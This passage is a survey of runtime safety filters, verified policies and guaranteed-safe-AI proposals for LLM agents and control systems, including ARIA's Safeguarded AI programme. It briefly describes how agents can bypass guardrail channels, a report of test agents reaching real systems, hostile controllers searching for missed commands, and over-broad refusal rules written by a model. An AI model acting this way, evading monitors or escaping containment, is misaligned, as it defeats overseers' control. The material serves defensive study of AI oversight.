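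Having the whole plan also lets CaMeLoT check some liveness properties, such as a rule that every open incident ticket must eventually be closed. The proof shows that every path through the plan calls the tool that closes the ticket, but not that the tool will work. CaMeLoT assumes that a loop could continue or end after any round, so it can reject safe plans. CaMeL still checks conditions that depend on values known only during operation. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even CaMeL's restricted version of Python has features, such as variables without fixed types, that make a program hard to analyse in advance.

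### Verified policies: VeriGuard and Cedar

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, use a language model to write the policy and a verifier to check it. From a request in plain English, the model produces a policy function in Python and a set of formal constraints on that function. The system runs automatic tests, then passes both to Nagini, a program verifier, which tries to prove

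{C_pre} p {C_post}.

The verifier tries to prove that if the conditions C_pre hold before policy p runs, the conditions C_post will hold afterwards. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and tries again. Miculicich and colleagues call this correct by construction, although in practice the verifier checks candidate policies after the model has generated them.

The proof leaves out two steps that depend on a language model. The first translates the English request into constraints, and the researchers say a user must check the result by hand. The second happens at runtime, when a model fills in the policy's arguments from the agent's text. If it extracts the wrong email recipient, the verified function will correctly apply the policy to the wrong person. This step also adds a language-model call to each check.

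On ASB, with each of four language models, no attacks succeeded against VeriGuard or against a simpler guardrail in which a language model judged each action directly. Agents completed more tasks with VeriGuard than with the simpler guardrail, at 63.3% against 40.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 85.1% against 68.3% with Claude Sonnet 4. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added formal verification. The benchmark therefore gives no evidence that formal verification stops more attacks, though it might stop attacks that ASB doesn't contain.

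What the filter does after detecting a violation made a large difference. These are the averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Response to a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the suspicious tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Ask for a new plan and block the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

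On Mind2Web-SC, a benchmark of rules about who may do what on websites, VeriGuard caught 99% to 100% of the forbidden actions. Between 5% and 9% of its refusals were mistaken.

Cedar is a policy language that Amazon Web Services built for ordinary applications, and it doesn't need a language model. Amazon uses it in its commercial Verified Permissions service. A Cedar policy permits or forbids a type of user to perform an action on a resource under stated conditions. In a sample application for managing task lists, one policy forbids interns from creating new lists.

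*Cedar* (2024) describes how its engineers modelled the policy language in Lean, a proof assistant, and proved important properties of the design. The working engine is written in Rust, so the proofs apply to it only where it behaves like the model. Software can also translate policies into formulas for an SMT solver, so an administrator can prove that reorganising a set of policies has not changed anyone's permissions.

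*How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that if a policy causes an error during evaluation, Cedar ignores that policy. A policy meant to forbid an action could therefore have no effect, which is one reason to check policies with Cedar's validator before using them. Neither the validator nor the solver can determine whether a policy should grant a permission, such as allowing interns to create lists.

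### Where the analogy with machines breaks down

In the example of the car and the wall, the safe set followed from the car's braking rate. No equation predicts which emails will do harm, so most of these policies describe something closer to a constraint set, a list of calls that are acceptable now. Such a list is enough if refusing a call is always harmless, because the filter can then stop the agent at any time without looking ahead. But if the agent has already taken money out of one account, blocking the payment into another can leave the transfer half finished, so the filter needs to consider later steps before it allows the first one.

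Harm also depends on circumstances that a rule may not mention. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent adjusting drug doses by itself might be acceptable in a research laboratory but not in a hospital. Somebody has to write a separate rule for each setting, and using a language model to write these rules introduces new mistakes.

When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write the AgentSpec rules, the rules stopped 87% of the risky programs, but they often covered only the sensitive files named in the examples. Asked to prevent dangerous pouring, o1 wrote a rule that banned the robot from pouring anything, even water for a houseplant. Its driving rules worked in five of eight scenarios, and one rule limited the car's speed in fog or rain only in the fast lane. For the robot, the paper reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, which would mean that the rules missed about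 29% of the dangers. Elsewhere it gives 95.56% as the share of dangers stopped, which contradicts the recall figure.

A series of calls can also be harmful even if each call is permitted. A rule that allows transfers of up to $100 allows fifty of them, unless it keeps a running total. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested rules that take earlier calls into account on recorded runs from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC. Where the recordings contained enough context, these rules distinguished attacks from normal behaviour better than rules about single actions. However, a recording can't show what an agent would have tried next if the filter had stopped it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) extends the theory of enforceable properties to tool-using LLM agents.

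An agent's actions can also bypass any of these filters, so a guarantee covers only the channels that the filter checks. For example, when Progent runs as a proxy between an agent and its external tools, it can't control tools built into the agent. In August 2026, OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents in supposedly isolated tests had reached real systems.

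### Learning to recover instead of refusing

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) tried to learn the missing safe set. They argue that a guardrail should judge an output by its consequences rather than its wording. They also argue that it should offer a way out of danger, because an agent that refuses to steer a fast-moving car can cause a crash.

They first define a margin ℓ that measures how far the world is from failure. For a shopping agent, ℓ is the user's budget minus the total in the cart. The value of a situation z, as the agent knows it from text, is

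V(z) = max over policies of (min over all later times of ℓ).

V is the worst future margin, the same quantity that the learned filter for spacecraft docking estimated. The safe set contains every situation where V is at least zero. A small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, learns to estimate V by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The resulting guardrail, ReGuard, uses the estimates to detect danger and choose a safer action.

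In the main experiment, a simulated car had to pass obstacles using only a written description of its surroundings. The table shows how often it reached the goal or failed when each system chose every action.

| System choosing the actions | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Controller that knew the car's true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's verdicts about single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
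| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Neither GPT model was trained on the task, and both are now old, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models. ReGuard's lead over the model trained on single actions is better evidence that long-term consequences matter.

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a filter on three other language models and compared it with a monitor that could only stop the car. The stopping monitor had the lowest failure rate because it ended the simulation before a crash, which is impossible with a real moving car, but it did not help the car reach its goal more often. Adding a separately trained recovery policy hardly helped either, even when that policy drove almost as well as the best controller if it chose every action. The monitor was trained only to detect whether the next action would cause a crash, so it often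 triggered the recovery policy when recovery was no longer possible.

In the shopping test, an agent could remove at most five items from a cart that was over a $50 budget. ReGuard succeeded on seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the same small model before training. GPT-4o also succeeded on seven, without special training.

In a third test, ReGuard could only advise another language model that played a human driver. Its advice raised the driver's success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%, and from 26.4% to 41.6% when the driver listened only to urgent warnings. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct manoeuvre each time, so the test mostly measured whether it could phrase the advice persuasively.

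ReGuard offers no guarantee, and its main weakness is that it overestimates its ability to recover. In the driving test, it recognised only 56% of the proposed actions from which it would fail to recover. It also learns one fixed safety requirement and needs a simulator that reliably shows when harm occurs. Pandya and colleagues call such simulators an open challenge for many kinds of agent. A shopping cart is easy to simulate, but what people will do after reading an email is much harder. Proposals for guarantees on general AI systems also need a model of the world that covers such effects.

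## Proposals to extend guarantees to general AI systems

The safeguards described so far each prevent a few stated harms in one setting, such as a tank overflowing or a spacecraft colliding with its target. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending such guarantees to AI systems in general, including systems more intelligent than people. It sets out a research agenda, not a working system. Critics agree that proofs are useful for software, but doubt that anyone can model the wider world well enough to prove much about it.

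### Three parts, graded by strength

A guaranteed safe AI system needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee could be a proof that a stated harm never happens or a proven upper limit on its probability, with a certificate that others can check.

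The world model is needed because most harms are outcomes, and a proof about outputs alone, like those for ACAS Xu, can't rule out harmful outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where it can't be exact, it should include too many possible outcomes rather than too few. The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect, as a safety filter does.

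Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against scientists' own | Plain language interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
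| 3 | Causal models fully audited by experts | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logical rules that rely on neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written rules whose parts people have audited | Automated search that also uses the AI's internal states |
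| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | Search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | As level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | Proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to follow |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" counts a guarantee as strong only if the verifier reaches level 8 or higher. The simulator search that found TaxiNet's failures would be at about level 4, and the proofs about ACAS Xu would be at about level 9. One system can also mix levels, for instance by using a very rigorous model of its sensors and a much weaker model of the people around it.

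### One proposed action on a power grid

Suppose an AI schedules a region's power stations and proposes shutting down a gas plant for the next hour. The specification requires supply to cover demand for the whole hour, even if the largest remaining power station fails. The world model sets these limits:

- Demand will be at most 9,600 MW.
- The other power stations will supply 8,000 MW, but the largest of them, which supplies 600 MW, may fail.
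- Wind farms will supply at least 1,500 MW.
- A battery can supply 500 MW for the whole hour.

In the worst case, supply is 8,000 − 600 + 1,500 + 500 = 9,400 MW, which is 200 MW too little. The verifier rejects the proposal and returns this case as a counterexample. The AI then proposes running the gas plant at 250 MW, which raises the worst-case supply to 9,650 MW, and the verifier approves. The worst-case sum is the certificate, and anyone can check it without knowing how the AI chose the plan.

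A realistic model would be far larger. It would have to include the limits of the power lines and look beyond the current hour, because a gas plant may take hours to restart. A plan that is safe now could leave the grid unable to meet demand later.

The approval also depends on the limits being right. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend a runtime monitor that looks for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and a trustworthy backup, since switching off a controller can be dangerous. If demand reached 9,700 MW, the proof would no longer apply, even if there were no blackout. The monitor would then hand control to a simpler scheduling program that relies on weaker assumptions. The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, which is what the monitor checks. This answers a commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, who objected that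 monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

A short formula allows for an imperfect model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at 0.1% an hour, this gives 97.6% for a day but only about 0.02% for a year. The real risk may be much lower than that implies, because a wrong model does not always cause a blackout, but a guarantee of 0.02% is worthless. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before renewal, when the model could also be corrected. Estimating ε is harder, because nobody can tell from a model how often it is wrong about things it leaves out.

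### ARIA's gatekeeper and what became of it

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to demonstrate this approach in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, first directed by Dalrymple. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper", an AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular application, such as balancing electricity grids or optimising clinical trials. The programme's three technical areas were mathematical tools, machine learning and applications.

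ARIA planned to give a non-profit organisation £18 million for the machine learning, but cancelled the competition for this funding in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary abilities without a dedicated team. ARIA redirected the money to the mathematical tools.

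ARIA also changed the applications it supported. Nine British research teams had received funding to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA let these projects continue but dropped the planned second phase on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It had hoped to show that a gatekeeper was much safer than open access to a general chatbot, but then concluded that it could no longer expect developers to keep high-risk AI from the public.

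The original plan also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the revised plan by Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, describes timely international agreement on this as less likely than before. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, mainly by using AI to write software with proofs of correctness.

By late 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page listed eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. In September, ARIA opened another call for teams to build verified software in eight-week cycles. A separate partner would test each system by attacking it.

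ARIA's main example of a physical application is a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the processes and begun working with companies on tests. ARIA reports no gatekeeper in control of a real grid, clinical trial or supply chain. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann still hopes to certify physical systems that combine an AI as the main controller with a runtime monitor and a backup controller. This is a form of the Simplex design and a much more modest goal than a gatekeeper for general AI.

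### The claim that proof is the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They reason that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. Finding a proof may take great intelligence, but a simple, reliable program can check it, so people can use a proof from an AI they don't trust.

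Tegmark and Omohundro's plan relies on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1998. Each program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and computer chips would not run a program without one. DNA synthesis machines and drones would also not operate without a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of these programs to be ordinary code, because the inner workings of neural networks seem too messy to verify. The networks would help discover the algorithms and write the code and proofs.

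If a guarantee means a proof, then almost by definition only a proof can provide one. The proof's coverage matters more, because "provably impossible" means impossible according to the model used in the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proposed remedy is to verify the hardware as well, from the sensors and memory chips upwards, which extends the model but still doesn't make it cover everything.

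Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, doubts that ordinary code can match neural networks at the tasks they do best. If it can't, developers would have a strong reason to keep using the networks, and someone would still have to make them safe.

### Proofs about models, not the world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that a proof can cover a system of symbols but not a machine in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to show that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander would not fail because of its own bugs. Mars missions have historically failed about half the time, but software accounts for only about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%. Dickson adds that proofs of physical safety would be worth a lot of money, so if they were practical, some machines would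 already have them.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. This is an advantage, but the assumptions may still be false. Hatfield-Dodds argues that using a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality closely enough.

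Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, rejects Dickson's description of the approach as a search for zero failure rates. A specification can allow a small probability of harm, and the guarantee can be an upper limit on that probability. The paper by Dalrymple and colleagues supports him, although Tegmark and Omohundro write about making harm impossible. Guaranteeing a limit of 1% still requires a model as sound as one used to guarantee zero.

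A capable AI also makes errors in the model more dangerous. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models, warns that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose an AI submits 10 safe plans and 990 unsafe ones. If the verifier approves all the safe plans and, because of errors in the model, 1% of the unsafe ones, about half of the approved plans will be unsafe. An AI that searched for the model's errors could do even more damage. A truly conservative model would avoid this problem because it would never count an unsafe plan as safe.

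### Modelling biology, people and harm

Tegmark and Omohundro want biochemical design systems to produce only designs that are provably safe for humans. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it in a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds adds that much of human biology is still unknown, so even unlimited computing power would not be enough.

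The simulation would also need accurate data about its starting point. Dickson cites a project at Google that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise the problem in a footnote and propose inferring the missing facts from data and allowing generously for uncertainty.

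Their more convincing reply is to choose narrower tasks. A DNA synthesis machine could provably refuse to make certain known pathogens, which requires checking a list but not simulating a body. This would be useful but would not stop a new pathogen. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a more ambitious system that would verify whether the risk from any given sequence is below a set limit. Dickson's objection applies fully to that system.

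Proponents of guaranteed safe AI suggest modelling people as a set of possible behaviours, with a proof that covers every one. The water tank's shield treats the people drawing water this way, but only because the engineer could set firm limits on the flow. Limits on what people might do after talking to a persuasive AI are much harder to find. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce such a model of human psychology, and nobody has yet demonstrated one.

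Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI becomes capable enough to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument lacks direct evidence, and it overlooks a difference between planning and verification. An AI carrying out a plan needs to predict the results of one course of action well, whereas a verifier has to rule out harm from every action it approves, using a model that people can trust. They themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and understandable.

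Even with a perfect world model, developers would still need to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the word is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can also depend on facts about the user's life. A measurable substitute may work well until an AI optimises for it and finds cases where it no longer tracks harm, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Dalrymple and colleagues again propose specifying limited properties for particular uses, as engineers already do for aircraft and medical devices.

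Dickson's last objection is that even for a simple machine, such as a DNA synthesiser, a buyer can check the proof but can't easily establish that the physical machine matches it, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. This is even harder for a chatbot on a distant server. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering. Ammann lists the problem among those that need further research, so critics and the programme's supporters largely agree on this point.

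### Cheaper proofs and the specification

The best-supported reply is that AI will greatly reduce the effort needed to produce proofs. Formal verification already works for small, critical pieces of software. In HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components such as seL4, the small core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by security experts on a helicopter and other real systems. But producing such proofs by hand takes enormous effort, which grows quickly with the size of the software.

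AI systems have become much better at proving theorems and verifying programs. In 2020, an OpenAI model proved 56.5% of the theorems in a test from MetaMath, a library of machine-checked mathematics, and a system from Meta reached 82.6% in 2022. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reports that the success rate of automatic program verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. AI was less successful at writing a program together with its proof, succeeding in 82% of cases in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

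The checker rejects failed attempts, so they waste only computing time, and even a 27% success rate can be useful. But these results don't show that AI can verify large software in everyday use. In 2026, Ammann wrote that AI agents could produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that verification had not kept up. ARIA is spending its £22 million to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware, so it still regarded the question as open in late 2026.

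Dickson accepts that AI will help with proving but expects it to help much less with models and specifications, where he thinks the main difficulties lie. In the power grid example, the specification required supply to cover demand. If "demand" means the power drawn by connected customers, the AI could meet this requirement by disconnecting a town. The proof would be valid, so even a faster verifier would approve the plan.

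Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. AI can help with this, for instance by finding cases where two draft specifications give different answers. An engineer who saw the disconnected town among those cases would add a rule against it. But if there is too little power, somebody still has to decide who loses it first. ARIA is funding social scientists to study how the people affected could take part in such decisions.

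## How runtime enforcement compares with testing and prior verification

Engineers can support a safety claim by testing the system, by proving properties of it before use, or by enforcing the requirement during operation. Testing works well for frequent failures, but testing for very rare ones would take impossibly long, which is a major reason to use proof and enforcement.

### How much testing a rare failure needs

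Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ, testers need a failure-free run so long that a system failing at that rate would get through it only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives

T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ.

Civil aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours requires 3 billion hours of failure-free testing to demonstrate. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to complete it. If one failure occurs during testing, the total rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

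Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made a similar argument about driverless cars in 2016. About 1.09 people die in crashes for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

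The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same. An update creates a different system, so strictly speaking the count starts again. Experience with the old version gives some reason to trust the new one, but TaxiNet got worse after one round of retraining that was meant to improve it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acknowledges in its AI roadmap, quoted by Unmanned Airspace, that the need to assure each update limits how often developers can release one.

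Simulators can produce test hours much faster than real flying or driving. But the results describe the simulated world, so someone still has to show that the simulation resembles the real world.

### Why a separate safeguard needs less testing

A safeguard splits the problem into parts that engineers can measure separately. The accident rate is approximately

r·p + f·q,

where

- r is the number of unsafe commands per hour from the primary controller;
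- p is the probability that the safeguard fails to stop an unsafe command;
- f is the number of nuisance interventions per hour;
- q is the probability that a nuisance intervention causes an accident.

For example, if r = 10⁻³, p = 10⁻⁴, f = 10⁻² and q = 10⁻⁶, the primary controller issues an unsafe command about once every 1,000 hours, and the safeguard misses one in 10,000 of these commands. Missed commands then cause 10⁻⁷ accidents an hour and nuisance interventions cause 10⁻⁸, for a total of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. Without the safeguard, the rate would be 10⁻³, about 9,000 times higher.

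Confirming that total by testing the whole system would take about 27 million hours without an accident. But p is a probability per unsafe command, so 30,000 independent trials without a failure are enough to support it. At a minute each, they take 500 hours. Testing p is faster because the testers issue the unsafe commands themselves. Waiting for the primary controller to produce 30,000 of them would take 30 million hours.

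Each such test gives 95% confidence in one number, so the confidence that all four are right could be as low as 80%. Testing each number to 98.75% confidence restores 95% overall and increases the number of trials from 30,000 to only about 44,000.

The value of q is a bigger problem. To support a value of 10⁻⁶, testers would need 3 million nuisance interventions without an accident. After 30,000, they could claim only that q is below 10⁻⁴, and the upper limit on the accident rate would be ten times higher. Engineers therefore have to rule out most of the harm by design, as the developers of Auto GCAS did when they put "do no harm" ahead of preventing collisions.

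The table shows what happens to the accident rate when one number changes.

| Change | Accidents per hour |
|---|---:|
| None | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Ten times as many unsafe commands (r = 10⁻²) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Safeguard stops every unsafe command (p = 0) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| One nuisance intervention every hour (f = 1) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The proof that a safety filter works holds for any primary controller, but a real safeguard occasionally fails, so the quality of the primary controller still matters. Ten times as many unsafe commands lead to about ten times as many accidents. A controller that has learned to rely on its filter, as some of the docking agents did, is therefore more dangerous even while the filter is on. A hostile controller is worse because it could search for commands that the safeguard misses, in which case the 30,000 trials would provide little evidence about p.

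Even in the favourable case, 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ is about a hundred times civil aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹. Meeting that limit with the same primary controller would require p below 10⁻⁶, which would take 3 million trials to test. At some point, proving the safeguard correct becomes easier than testing it further, but a proof is possible only if the safeguard is simple. The formula also leaves out any accident that the specification does not cover.

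### When one fault defeats both parts

The calculation assumes that the safeguard works as well in a real emergency as it did in the trials. Suppose instead that one unsafe command in a hundred results from a sensor fault that also blinds the monitor. The safeguard always fails in those cases, so its overall probability of failure is

0.01 + 0.99 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 0.0101.

The accident rate is now about 10⁻⁵ an hour, roughly 90 times higher than before. Improving the safeguard hardly helps, because the rate would still be about 10⁻⁵ even if it stopped every unsafe command not caused by a shared fault. Shared faults would matter less than the safeguard's own failures only if they caused fewer than one in 10,000 unsafe commands.

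The 30,000 trials would not reveal the problem, because the testers issued the unsafe commands while the sensors were working. To measure how often a shared fault causes an unsafe command, testers need unsafe commands that arise naturally. Collecting 30,000 of those takes 30 million hours, slightly longer than testing the whole system directly. Butler and Finelli similarly argued that no practical experiment can show that separately written versions of a redundant program fail independently at the rates that matter. Testing the two parts separately reduces the testing needed only if engineers have another reason to believe the parts fail independently.

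That reason usually has to come from the design. Boeing's taxiing network steered by camera, while Collins Aerospace's preferred monitor used GPS. The Cruise car, however, chose its fallback using the same poor tracking that had contributed to the crash. Cofer says a monitor can watch the network's inputs, its internal activity, its outputs or the state of the whole system. Monitoring the system's state, such as the aircraft's position, checks the safety requirement directly, but the monitor needs a source for that state other than the network's own sensors.

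### Searching a design for shared faults

Engineers can look for shared faults before they build anything. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues did this in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) for "Have Leash", a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. A barrier filter would prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside the test range. An envelope monitor would hand control to an onboard safety pilot if speed, angle of attack or similar quantities went outside set limits, and the pilot could also take over at any time.

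Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) begins with a list of unacceptable losses, such as a death or a destroyed aircraft, and the hazards that could lead to them. Engineers then draw a diagram of every signal that passes between people and components. They ask whether each signal would be dangerous if it were wrong, missing, too early or too late, or if it lasted too long or ended too soon. They work out how each dangerous case could arise and write requirements to prevent it. The method can therefore find dangerous combinations of components that each work as designed.

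In the Have Leash diagram, the network, the filter and the envelope monitor all receive the same reports of both aircraft's positions. If the lead's reported position is false, the network could therefore steer the wingman towards the lead and the filter could allow it. The study lists a loss of GPS among the scenarios that could end in a collision. It requires both aircraft to check that each reported value is reasonable, and a contingency plan for when the wingman becomes too uncertain of the lead's position.

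The safety pilot is better protection against this fault because he or she can look out of the window. Within 500 feet of the lead, the wingman is supposed to stay at or below the lead's altitude so that the pilot can keep the lead in sight. However, the network learns this only as a preference in training, and the filter does not enforce it. An operational drone would have no pilot on board.

The analysis also exposed a gap in the design. The crew might have to enter a new test-range boundary during flight, but the filter can keep the aircraft inside a boundary only if the aircraft starts far enough from the edge. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues therefore added a check that the aircraft's starting position is safe before the filter receives the new boundary.

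STPA does not produce an accident rate. The study leaves the acceptable rates of missed detections and false alarms, which determine p and f, for the designers to set later. Some of its planned flights use a scripted controller in place of the network, which would let the testers issue unsafe commands on purpose.

### Testing, proof and enforcement side by side

The table compares the three approaches, with examples from the cases.

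| | Testing | Verification before use | Runtime enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | An upper limit on the failure rate | A stated property of a component or model | That a stated harm does not happen during operation |
| Conditions it covers | Those the testers sampled | Every input in a stated range | Every command from any controller, while the assumptions hold |
| What engineers must trust | That the tests resemble real use | The specification, the model and the verifier | The specification, model, sensors, monitor and backup |
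| Cost of a software update | New tests | A new proof | New estimates of r and f, but no new proof of the safeguard |
| Effect on performance | None | None in operation, but it may rule out large networks | Nuisance interventions and some computing time |
| Typical failure | A condition nobody tested, such as the aircraft's shadow in TaxiNet's images | A property that is true but not sufficient, as in ACAS Xu encounters that ended in collisions | A false picture of the situation, as in the Cruise crash |

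Enforcement has the clearest advantage when developers keep changing the primary controller. They would have to redo the proofs for a new ACAS Xu network, but a filter's proof still holds after any update that doesn't change the machine or the monitor's sensors.

Of the three methods, only runtime enforcement can itself cause an accident, because testing and verification finish before the system goes into service. Enforcement also needs a safe alternative at every moment, which a car in traffic may not have. Verification does not need one, but it works best for small networks with a few meaningful inputs. Testing is the least conclusive, but only testing can reveal a harm missing from the specification, because people watching a test may notice something that nobody thought to write down.

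In practice, engineers combine the three methods. In the scheme Zheng and colleagues propose, testing finds how a system fails and helps set the monitors' thresholds, while verification produces the monitors and constraints that the runtime layer applies. Counterexamples from tests also show where the formal models need correcting.

### What a safeguard's own evidence looks like

Enforcement shifts the burden of proof from the primary controller to the safeguard, but a study of military certification shows that this burden can still be heavy. The US armed forces certify an aircraft by determining whether it meets the criteria for its class. Their handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, assumes that engineers can verify the controller directly. A 2022 U.S. Air Force advisory, *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality*, states that neural networks typically do not meet all of the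 handbook's expectations for software, and that project teams may need special architectures and tailored criteria.

*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) describes what such tailoring could look like for a neural network behind a barrier filter. The researchers reviewed two sections of the handbook, one of them on software, and found only two criteria that were impractical to meet in the usual way. One requires an evaluation showing that the software does not contribute to hazardous events. The other requires a plan for verifying every function of the system.

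For these criteria, they wrote an assurance argument, a tree of claims each supported by evidence or narrower claims. The top claim is that the combined system gives safe commands even when the network's own command is unsafe. The claims below it are that every command passes through the filter, that the filter's calculation finishes in time, and that each barrier function is correct. The filter must also be able to satisfy all the barrier conditions at once.

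The whole argument requires 51 pieces of evidence, although the study's breakdown by type adds up to 55. The most common type is proofs and mathematical analyses, with 11 items. Another 13 items concern the inputs and results of simulations, and six are expert reviews. To support a barrier function, for example, engineers would need its derivation, a table of the largest disturbances it allows for, the known delays in the control system, and simulations of unusual cases in a more detailed model than the one used to design the filter. They would also test the complete system in representative scenarios, which supports the argument but can't establish it alone.

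A filtered system still needs proofs about the filter's logic and tests of the model behind it. The filter makes only part of the network's examination unnecessary. Rowanhill and colleagues say that their argument only partly satisfies the criterion on hazardous events, because the filter prevents only the hazards in its specification. They did not have time to analyse other important sections, including those on systems and control behaviour. Their design was also abstract, so the study shows how a team could argue for certification but does not show that an aircraft has passed.

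### What standards and regulators accept

The most direct support for runtime assurance comes from F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), published by the international standards organisation ASTM. It presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function during its design. The architecture has an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. These parts must meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires, while the complex function may be a neural network or car software whose source code nobody can inspect. A human can serve as either the complex function or the recovery function. The committee wrote the standard mainly for drones, but one of its worked examples is a ground collision avoidance system.

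*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes this standard and its predecessor as the first certification recommendations for runtime assurance. The paper also calls runtime assurance the most likely way to certify advanced controllers in the near term, until engineers can prove enough about neural networks directly. ASTM's 2026 volume of standards still includes the 2021 edition.

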